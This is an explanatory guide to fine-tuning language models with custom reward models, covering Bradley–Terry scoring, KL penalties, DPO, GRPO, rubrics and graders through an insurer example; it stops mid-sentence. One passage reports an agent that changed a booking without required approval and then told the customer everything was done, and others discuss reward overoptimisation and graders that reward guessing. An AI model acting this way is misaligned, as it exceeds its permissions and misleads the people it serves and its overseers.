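# Fine-tuning a language model with a custom reward model

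## How a reward model shapes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text that came before. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, until it predicts well how such writing continues. At this stage, the model does not answer questions reliably. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may continue the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

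In much of that training, the language model generates responses to a prompt, a reward model gives each response a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are responses.

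Most chat models are trained with a *generic reward*, a score that represents what people in general find helpful, honest and harmless. A *custom reward* uses the same mathematics, but its scores are based on the requirements of one person, organisation or task.

### From example answers to comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People, or a stronger model, write example answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) in those answers. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and gives the later stages something to improve on. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the method does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. The method also pushes the model to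 imitate every example, including the poor ones.

Someone who cannot write a good legal summary may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. Reward models are therefore usually trained on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

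P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have the same score, raters are predicted to choose each half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, they are predicted to choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 points and 95% for a gap of 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

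Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the reward model's predictions, and a score means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

To build the reward model, developers typically take the language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs one number. They then train it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

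loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred response 1 point lower. Pairs in the wrong order therefore change the parameters most, while a pair in the right order with a gap of 3 points has almost no further effect.

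In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether fitted scores predict preferences at the rates the formula gives, using comparisons held back from training. When a reward model was trained only on judgments of helpfulness, its predicted rates very nearly matched the actual ones. A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. The test covered only responses like those in the data, and the researchers found that the scores became unreliable when training pushed the policy towards much higher ones.

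### Reward minus distance

That unreliability explains why the policy is not simply set loose on the score. The standard objective has two terms:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The *reference model* is a fixed copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy. It is the average, over many responses generated by the policy, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and its unit is the nat. A policy that gives each of its responses twice the probability the reference model gave has moved by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for each nat.

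Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Without a restraint like this, training can keep raising the score after the responses have stopped improving, a failure known as overoptimisation.

The objective has an exact solution, set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference model gives two replies equal probability and the reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.9, then with β at 0.7 the higher-scoring reply gets 73% of the probability. With β at 0.1, it gets 99.9%. With β at 7, it gets about 52%, so training has hardly changed the probabilities.

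In this solution, a response that the reference model almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is large relative to β, so the starting model matters as much as the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a β copied from another project is of little use unless the rewards are on the same scale.

### From single tasks to general assistants

The method began with simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, which Christiano and colleagues trained by showing people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asking which was better. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although nobody had a good idea of how to write a reward for a backflip by hand.

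Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to summarising Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on example summaries. Some of the gain came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate over the human summaries by about five points.

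Researchers extended this training to general assistants in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, described InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by running the whole sequence on its customers' varied requests. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the final reinforcement learning. Raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 preference pairs. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Bai and colleagues built a similar assistant at Anthropic, with separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in the last phase of the project they retrained on new comparisons roughly every week.

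Preference training is now one stage among several. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes recipes in which developers first train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then merge their skills into one model. He counts nine specialists for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Much of even a general-purpose model's behaviour may therefore now come from rewards built for particular tasks. The generic reward is still the part that represents people's taste and judgment.

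### Whose judgments the generic reward averages

The raters do not represent people in general. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and say that the model learned the preferences of a specific group rather than any broader "human values". At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the early data, and Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

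These raters often disagreed. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. On the narrower task of summarising, with close supervision, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

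Reward scores can still be useful when raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters in their training data. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters, at least within a pool recruited and instructed in the same way.

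A standard reward model loses the disagreement among raters because it returns one number per response, whoever is asking. If 70 of 100 raters prefer reply A, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is about 0.85. If 50 prefer the short reply and 50 prefer the long one, the best-fitting gap is 0, the same as if nobody cared about length. Such a score doesn't help an organisation that has a firm view on length.

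Using a language model as the rater does not restore the individual differences that averaging removes. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' agency, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses. The typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement. The agreement between OpenAI's model o3 and the human average was 0.58. This makes o3 useful for estimating the average opinion cheaply, but it is not evidence that o3 can predict what a particular user wants.

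Raters leave some requirements unchecked. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken links. Raters who do not open links will not look up a clause in an insurance policy either.

### What "the user" can mean

A custom reward starts from someone's own requirements, and "the user" whose requirements they are may be a person, an organisation or a task.

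A reward tailored to one person reflects that person's taste and circumstances. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models handle this case. It pairs each query with one user's profile and two responses, one that follows that user's own criteria and one that violates them. A reward model passes only if it scores the first response higher. The correct ranking of the same two responses could be reversed for another user.

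An organisation's requirements come from its policies, legal position and commercial interests. These can differ from its users' interests. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the users may not want.

A task reward measures success at one kind of work, regardless of who asked for it. The Reddit summariser of 2020 was trained with this kind of reward. Another example is a model trained on mathematics problems with known answers, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

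The running example is a fictional insurer that wants an assistant to answer policyholders' questions in short replies that cite the right policy clause and never promise payment. "The user" here means the insurer, whose preferences may differ from a policyholder's. Someone with a flooded kitchen, for example, would probably prefer a long, kind message saying that the money is on its way.

The insurer could give a general language model a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and ask it for a score, instead of using a reward model in the narrow sense, a network trained on preference pairs. A model used this way is a *judge model*. Lambert treats judge models as a variant of reward modelling, and the broad sense of "reward model" includes them because the training algorithm receives a number either way. *Grader* is a wider term for any procedure that turns a response into a score, including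 a few lines of code. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that OpenAI is now winding down, shows a mixed grader for questions about a company's security policy. Half the score comes from an exact match on a yes, no or "needs review" field, and half from a judge model that compares the explanation with the policy.

### Prompting, example answers and direct preference optimisation

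The insurer has other ways of getting the behaviour it wants, and they differ in what they change and in what they need.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The insurer puts its rules at the start of every conversation and can change them quickly. But nothing in the process measures whether replies follow the rules or corrects the model when they do not.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the language model's parameters by training it to imitate several hundred good replies written by the insurer's staff. None of the examples are marked as bad, so the model can learn the rule against promising payment only from the absence of such promises in the replies. Training on a reward uses whole responses that the model itself has produced, and makes good ones more probable and poor ones less probable. OpenAI makes the same distinction between its two services, one of which trains on fixed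 correct answers and the other on a grader's score for every candidate response.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is closer to reward-based training than it looks. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and turned it around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

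The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The resulting loss needs only the preference pairs, the policy and the reference model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. It requires no separate reward model and no generating or scoring of responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

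Standard DPO is simpler, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs. As the policy changes, it starts to produce responses unlike any in the set, and the set contains no judgments of them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve mathematics problems, offers indirect evidence that this matters. It compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. Training on new answers from the current policy gave about the same results early on as training on answers generated once by the starting model, and clearly better results later. The insurer can also use a separate scorer to test replies after training is over.

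### One training step at the insurer

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that many recent projects use for reward-based training. Older methods trained an additional network to estimate how high a score to expect on each prompt, so that the algorithm could distinguish high scores due to good responses from those due to easy prompts. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

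Suppose a policyholder writes that a burst pipe has flooded the kitchen and asks whether their insurance covers it. The language model generates four replies. The table uses invented scores to show how a generic reward model and the insurer's own grader might rate each one.

| Reply | Generic score | Generic advantage | Custom score | Custom advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and warm, says the insurer will pay | 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
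| B: friendly, cites the right clause, adds much general advice | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C: two sentences, right clause, says a claims handler will decide | 0.4 | −0.56 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| D: the number of the right clause and nothing else | 0.2 | −1.30 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The *advantage* of a reply is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Both sets of scores average 0.55. The generic scores differ from the average by 0.35, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.35. The squares of these differences average 0.0725, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.27. Dividing each difference by 0.27 gives advantages of 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. For the custom scores, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.2. These calculations use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), where the sum of squares is divided by the number of replies.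 Software that divides by one less than that number gives advantages about 13% smaller here, with the same signs.

The algorithm then assigns each token in a reply that reply's advantage. It adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each update. With a 20% limit, for instance, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a fifth in that update, raising it further no longer improves the training objective.

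When the insurer's grader replaces the generic one and the rest of the procedure stays the same, training has the opposite effect on the probability of each of the four replies. The model moves towards long replies that promise payment under the generic reward, and towards the two-sentence reply with the clause under the custom reward.

Reply D gives only a clause number, which is a poor answer to someone standing in a flooded kitchen. Its custom advantage is still positive because two of the other three replies scored lower. GRPO rewards a reply for being better than the rest of its group, so the least bad reply in a bad group still gets a positive advantage.

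*DeepSeekMath* put the KL penalty directly into the loss as a separate term, with its coefficient β set to 0.04, whereas earlier work had usually subtracted the penalty from the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows β to be zero in its statement of the method, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out. Without the penalty, clipping still limits each update, but nothing in the objective limits how far the policy drifts over thousands of updates.

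Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If the insurer's grader gave three replies 0.55 and the fourth 0.56, the fourth would receive an advantage of 1.73, more than reply C received for being far better than the others. Random variation of a hundredth in a judge model's scores can therefore produce a strong training signal.

If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, whether the replies were all excellent or all useless. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that this is especially an issue on hard problems, where nearly every attempt scores 0. OpenAI's guide warns that training will not help a model whose scores are all at the minimum or all at the maximum.

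A larger group is more likely to contain a successful reply. Suppose the insurer's grader gave only 1 or 0, and the starting model cited the right clause in one reply out of fifty. A group of four replies would then contain no success 92% of the time. A group of 64, the number *DeepSeekMath* used per prompt, would contain none 27% of the time, but would require generating sixteen times as many replies.

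## Deciding whether a custom reward is needed

The insurer should try the cheaper options first, starting with a prompt and then fine-tuning on example answers, and use a custom reward only if both fall short. OpenAI describes a similar process, in which developers first write tests to establish a baseline, then prompt the model with instructions and relevant context, and fine-tune only for some uses.

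For its baseline, the insurer could have a claims handler mark the right clause for each of 200 real questions, then count how many of the model's replies cite that clause, are short and contain no promises. Without this number, the insurer cannot tell whether a later, more expensive step has improved the replies.

### How often general judgment misses what a user wants

A custom reward is useful only where the generic one would rank responses differently from the user. *Personalized RewardBench*, from the University of California, Davis, measures how often this happens with individual tastes. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with about five criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that followed the criteria and one that avoided them.

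Five annotators divided the responses among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5. Responses written to follow the user's criteria averaged about 4.9 on those criteria, while responses written to avoid them averaged about 1.5. The two groups were close in general quality. Both averaged between 4.3 and 5 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the responses that avoided the criteria scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower.

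In the main test, reward models had to pick the right response without seeing the criteria or the user's profile (a selection of their earlier posts). Random guessing would be right half the time. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% on lifestyle questions and slightly less on the other two subjects. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of some other models.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
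|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the user's criteria and profile | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork 8B, a general reward model | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Personalised Bradley–Terry model, 8B | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| Personalised Bradley–Terry model, 8B, with profile | 60.7 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Personalised Bradley–Terry model, 3B | 69.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |

The researchers attribute the better-than-chance scores to overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would also consider helpful. The small difference in general quality may also have raised the scores, so 76% probably overstates how well a general model guesses purely personal taste.

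Once Gemini had the criteria, it was right at least 97.8% of the time. It had written the responses from those criteria, which could have made the task easier. But Qwen2.5-32B also agreed with the human annotators on 97.5% of pairs when it had the criteria. The general models could judge well enough but had lacked information about what the user wanted.

Fine-tuning reward models for personalisation mostly did not supply that knowledge. Five methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B scored between 49% and 68% without profiles, and most did worse than the general reward models.

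This benchmark doesn't test personalisation fairly at its best, because such methods normally learn from many choices by the same person and it has only one question per user. The researchers had to adapt the methods to work from a profile of the user, and trained them on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where other people rate chatbots. Adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject on the 8B model, but the gains were usually a few points.

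The personalised models were also far smaller than Gemini, but size explains only part of the gap. Skywork's general reward model uses the same 8B Llama base as the personalised Bradley–Terry model, yet beat it by 7 to 11 points in every subject. A 3B Bradley–Terry version also beat the 8B one by 10 to 14 points. Because the results depend so much on the base model, they are weak evidence about how a reward model trained on plenty of the user's own comparisons would perform. They do show that a personalised reward model doesn't necessarily fit a user better than a general one.

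Putting raw profiles into the general reward models lowered their accuracy. Training a separate model to turn each profile into written criteria recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile.

Training with a poorly fitting reward can also make the policy worse than it was before training. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with each of six general reward models, and had a judge model score the results against each user's criteria. The average score was 0.14 before training, 0.33 after training with the best reward model, and 0.08 after training with the worst. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, and a higher penalty might have limited the damage.

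### What a prompt can and cannot do

Gemini used only a prompt to write the responses that followed the users' criteria. In the first round of checking, annotators sent back 92 of those 2,830 responses (about 3%). If users can write down what they want, a strong model can usually provide it in a single answer without further training. The insurer's rules on length, clauses and promises fit in one paragraph, so it has good reason to start with a prompt.

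A prompt is less dependable when a rule has to hold every time over a task with many steps. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark for these cases, with 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. An AI agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and code then checks the final records.

In one task from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and train), made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded the difference, closed the ticket and told the traveller that everything was done. A rater reading only the conversation would probably have given it a high score.

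A stronger model is another option to try before training. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of Microsoft's results, Qwen3.8-27B passed 38 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 241. That gap is far larger than most fine-tuning produces, but even Opus failed at least once on more than half the tasks.

### What example answers can and cannot do

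If the prompt isn't enough, the insurer can fine-tune the model on good replies written by its staff. This works well when the hard part is learning a format or convention. *Dissecting Post-Training* found that, for converting documents to text, examples were better at teaching layout and formatting rules, while rewards were better at improving the content. Using examples first and rewards afterwards produced large improvements.

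Examples can also teach a model the answers without the rule behind them. *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to use a company's private naming scheme for equipment. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could give the right tag when a question contained the word "tag", but it invented a plausible name when the word was missing. More examples did not fix this, but a short run of GRPO with about 250 lines of hand-written reward code did. This was one engineer's project, but the failure would be easy to recognise elsewhere because the model does well on questions phrased like its examples and badly on the same questions in other words.

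Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* (2025) compared the two methods on three tasks. Jesson did the comparison for TensorZero, which makes software for running such experiments.

- The first task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Reinforcement fine-tuning on 10 examples improved the results. Supervised fine-tuning on the full set of 127 improved them more, at a fraction of the cost.
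- On tasks in a computer terminal, reinforcement fine-tuning on just two conversations gave a significant improvement, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse.
- On retail customer service, supervised fine-tuning won, and reinforcement fine-tuning left the model worse than before.

Customer service is the closest of these to the insurer's task, so the result is evidence against going straight to a custom reward. But the training sets were tiny, and Jesson used OpenAI's o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning and GPT-4.1 mini for supervised fine-tuning, so the difference in results could come from the models as well as the methods.

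Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) made a more controlled comparison, using public data and tasks of controlled difficulty to examine what GRPO adds after supervised fine-tuning. It found that headroom, the distance between a model's score and the maximum, was not enough by itself for GRPO to help. If the insurer's model still cites the wrong clause in 30% of replies after supervised fine-tuning, that is a reason to run a small trial with a reward, but it does not mean the trial will succeed.

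### Conditions for training on a reward

OpenAI set out conditions for its reinforcement fine-tuning service, and most of them apply to any training that uses a grader.

Experts have to agree on the right answer. OpenAI suggests testing this by giving several qualified people the same instructions and information as the model and checking whether they independently reach the same answer. If they do not, the grader will reward a response that half of them consider wrong. The insurer's claims handlers would probably agree on which clause covers a burst pipe, but much less often on whether a reply sounds curt. InstructGPT's raters agreed on less than three quarters of comparisons, so the generic reward would not meet this condition. Its developers could average out some of the disagreement over tens of thousands of comparisons, which an organisation with a few hundred examples cannot do.

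The model also has to succeed some of the time, or training has nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning can sometimes produce those first successes, which is another reason to try it first.

Scores must vary within a group of answers, since equal scores give no training signal. In *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, rather than a pass or fail. OpenAI considers tasks on which human experts consistently agree and current models struggle the best candidates for reinforcement fine-tuning.

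Guessing must not earn a high score. Suppose the insurer's grader checked only whether a reply correctly said "covered" or "not covered", and 70% of the questions were about covered losses. A model that always answered "covered" would score 0.7 without reading a policy. Training would reinforce that habit and any faulty reasoning that preceded the answer. If the reply also had to name the right clause out of 40, a random choice of clause would be correct only 2.5% of the time. For this reason, OpenAI recommends open-ended answers or more categories, and a balanced set of questions so that no single answer is right most of the time.

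Finally, a grader must be able to score every response without human involvement. OpenAI advises against the method if neither code nor a judge model can do this. If the conditions are met, it suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to see whether training helps before paying for a larger dataset.

### Gains that companies have reported

OpenAI published results from early customers when it opened the service for o4-mini in 2025. The table shows those results as VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported them. F1 is a score from 0 to 100% that falls when a model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

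| Company | Task | Reported result | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance AI | Tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy | Not given |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians | Not given |
| Harvey | Extracting legal citations | F1 improved by 20% | Not given |
| Runloop | Writing code for payments | 12% improvement | Not given |
| Milo | Complex scheduling | 25 points more correct | Not given |
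| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 of 90% | 86% |

Only SafetyKit's result includes a starting score. If Accordance's model had started at 50%, for example, a 39% improvement could mean a final score of 69.5% if the gain is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Ambience compared its model with physicians, so its figure does not show how much the training added. OpenAI was selling the service and chose which customers to present. None of the results in VentureBeat's list compare reinforcement fine-tuning with a better prompt or with supervised fine-tuning.

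In Microsoft's ThinkingBox experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks outside the benchmark for 50 steps with GRPO, using the database check as the reward. Kundu and Milletari report that the number of benchmark tasks passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In the hotel task, the trained model left the booking and payments alone every time. PyTorchKR, citing a separate post by Microsoft and Hugging Face, reports that the overall success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8% of 10,140 attempts.

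In the same results, the number of tasks that the model solved at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The insurer would want this for an assistant that usually, but not always, follows its rules. Such training would not help much with questions that the model never gets right.

Microsoft had also chosen its training tasks to suit the method. It ran the model on candidate tasks before training and kept 187 on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Microsoft has not published these tasks, and it describes the benchmark inconsistently, as a test in new areas of business in the post but as new tasks in the same areas in the notes accompanying the code. An organisation should therefore be cautious about expecting the same gain on work unlike its training tasks.

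Training with rewards has also improved models on work that code cannot check. The company Paper Instruments trained the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash on professional documents such as investment memos, with a reward tailored to each task. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports an average improvement of 4.1 points over the original model on six benchmarks.

In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn ordinary questions into database queries. People score about 93% on the benchmark they used, and the best general models score in the mid-80s. The tuned model scored higher than people after training with a redesigned reward and a dataset that experts had verified. The researchers made both changes because existing data and rewards for the task contained errors, so the result depended on expert work as well as on the training algorithm.

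### A supplier that is leaving and those that remain

OpenAI is closing the service behind most of the customer results above. Under its published schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the same has applied to customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to create new training jobs.

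OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the closure, and neither do the excerpts from its email that a customer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether custom rewards work, but it strongly suggests that depending on one supplier is risky.

That risk extends to models that customers have already trained, because OpenAI will keep each one running only until it retires the base model. In October 2026, for example, it gave notice that it plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. Customers can keep their examples and graders but have to train again on a different model.

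Other suppliers expanded their services during the same year. Microsoft extended o4-mini training to more than 13 regions of its Azure cloud in April 2026, at lower prices, and made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available to approved customers in May. Amazon introduced the method for its own Nova models in December 2025 and added the open-weight models gpt-oss-20B, from OpenAI, and Qwen3 32B, from Alibaba, in February 2026. Amazon's customers write the reward function as a small program that the service runs on each response.

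Zhu and colleagues used Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service for open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, also used Tinker to train models to predict world events. An organisation with its own hardware does not need a training service. NVIDIA's *How to Train an AI Agent for Command-Line Tasks* shows how to run GRPO with a custom check on a single graphics processor, using a 9-billion-parameter model. With an open-weight model, the insurer could keep using its tuned version as long as it was willing to host and maintain it.

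### What it costs

OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training on o4-mini at launch, plus the cost of any OpenAI model used as a grader. In Jesson's test on finding names, reinforcement fine-tuning on 10 examples cost $65.07, including $15.07 for grading. Supervised fine-tuning cost $0.09 on the same examples and $0.41 on the full set. For the two terminal conversations, reinforcement fine-tuning cost $168.57 and supervised fine-tuning cost $0.70.

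Despite these ratios, the sums are small for a company. If a claims handler needed five minutes to mark the right clause for each of the insurer's 200 test questions, the work would take about 17 hours and would probably cost more than either of Jesson's training runs. Writing the grader, checking it against experts and repeating the training after a mistake add to the cost. Computing can also become expensive for larger jobs. According to Microsoft's guide, the company's service automatically pauses a job when training and grading costs reach $5,000, but if the customer resumes the job, there is no further limit on the bill.

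Running costs may matter more than training costs for an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day. Paper Instruments reports that its tuned model costs $0.13 per task on the company's own test, compared with $6.96 for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored less than three points higher. Most of that saving comes from choosing a small model. Training cut the text the model generated by only 6.5%, so at the same price per token the untrained version would cost about $0.14. The insurer should test a small model with a good prompt before attributing any saving to a custom reward.

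## Turning requirements into a rubric or other grader

If a prompt and example answers both fall short, the insurer has to build a grader. The insurer wants short replies that cite the right clause and never promise payment, but that doesn't specify how short a reply must be, which clause is right for a given question, or whether "you should be fine" counts as a promise. The insurer has to settle points like these in advance because the grader will score every reply the model generates in training.

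One way to build a grader is to split the desired behavior into separate requirements, choose how to check each one, and decide how to combine the results into a single number.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it can express | What it costs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Anything a program can compute from the text, such as length, format or forbidden words | Little for text, more if the program has to run software | Misses meaning: a ban on "we will pay" lets through "the money is on its way" |
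| Reference answer | Agreement with a known right answer, by exact match or a judge model's comparison | An expert's time for every question | Exact matching rejects a right answer in other words |
| Rubric read by a judge model | Any requirement that someone can put into words | Writing the criteria, plus one or more model calls per reply | The judge misreads the reply, or the rubric leaves something out |
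| Learned preferences | Qualities that raters recognise but cannot define | Many comparisons by raters, then training | Picks up unintended patterns, such as a liking for long replies |

Code is the best choice for checking the 120-word limit, because a program counts words correctly every time. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, note that judge models that only read a response struggle with such mechanical constraints, even when the rubric states them. Code is harder to use when it has to run something. For AI agents that repair software, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points to the resources needed to set up a separate test environment for each task, and to test results that can be sparse or brittle.

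A reference answer works well for grading the clause number, because a claims handler can identify one right answer per question. It works less well for grading whole replies, because two good replies to the same policyholder may have few words in common.

A reward model trained on raters' preferences suits qualities such as warmth, but the reasons behind the raters' choices stay hidden in its parameters. If the insurer changes its rule on length, it can edit a rubric in a minute, but it would need new comparisons and another round of training to update a reward model.

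*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Used as a judge with written principles and no further training, Qwen3-8B averaged 82.6% on four tests of whether it picked the preferred response. A reward model that Skywork had trained from the same base on 26 million preference pairs averaged 77.6%, though it scored about three points higher on two of the four tests.

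### OpenAI's questionnaire grader

The mixed grader in OpenAI's guide combines code and a judge model to score answers about a fictional company's security policy. The code scores the model's verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") as 1 if it matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The judge model, GPT-4o, receives the policy, a reference explanation and the model's explanation, and returns a number from 0 to 1.

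The judge's instructions describe five levels, from 1.0 for an explanation that fully agrees with the policy down to 0 for one that is completely wrong or invents policy details. They also include scored examples, without which the meaning of "partially correct" would be left to the judge. The policy mentions encryption of stored data but not of data in transit, so an explanation that claims both scores 0.5. The vague "All data is protected with encryption" scores 0.25.

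The two results count equally:

score = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

If the verdict and the explanation each have a weight of 0.5, a right verdict with a half-good explanation scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A wrong verdict with a perfect explanation scores 0.5, the same as a right verdict with a worthless explanation, but a customer who reads only the verdicts would not consider them equally good.

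The judge's input also leaves out the verdict. So if the model answers "yes" and then correctly explains that the policy does not mention encryption in transit, the explanation gets full marks and the grader doesn't detect the contradiction.

A different formula would fix both problems:

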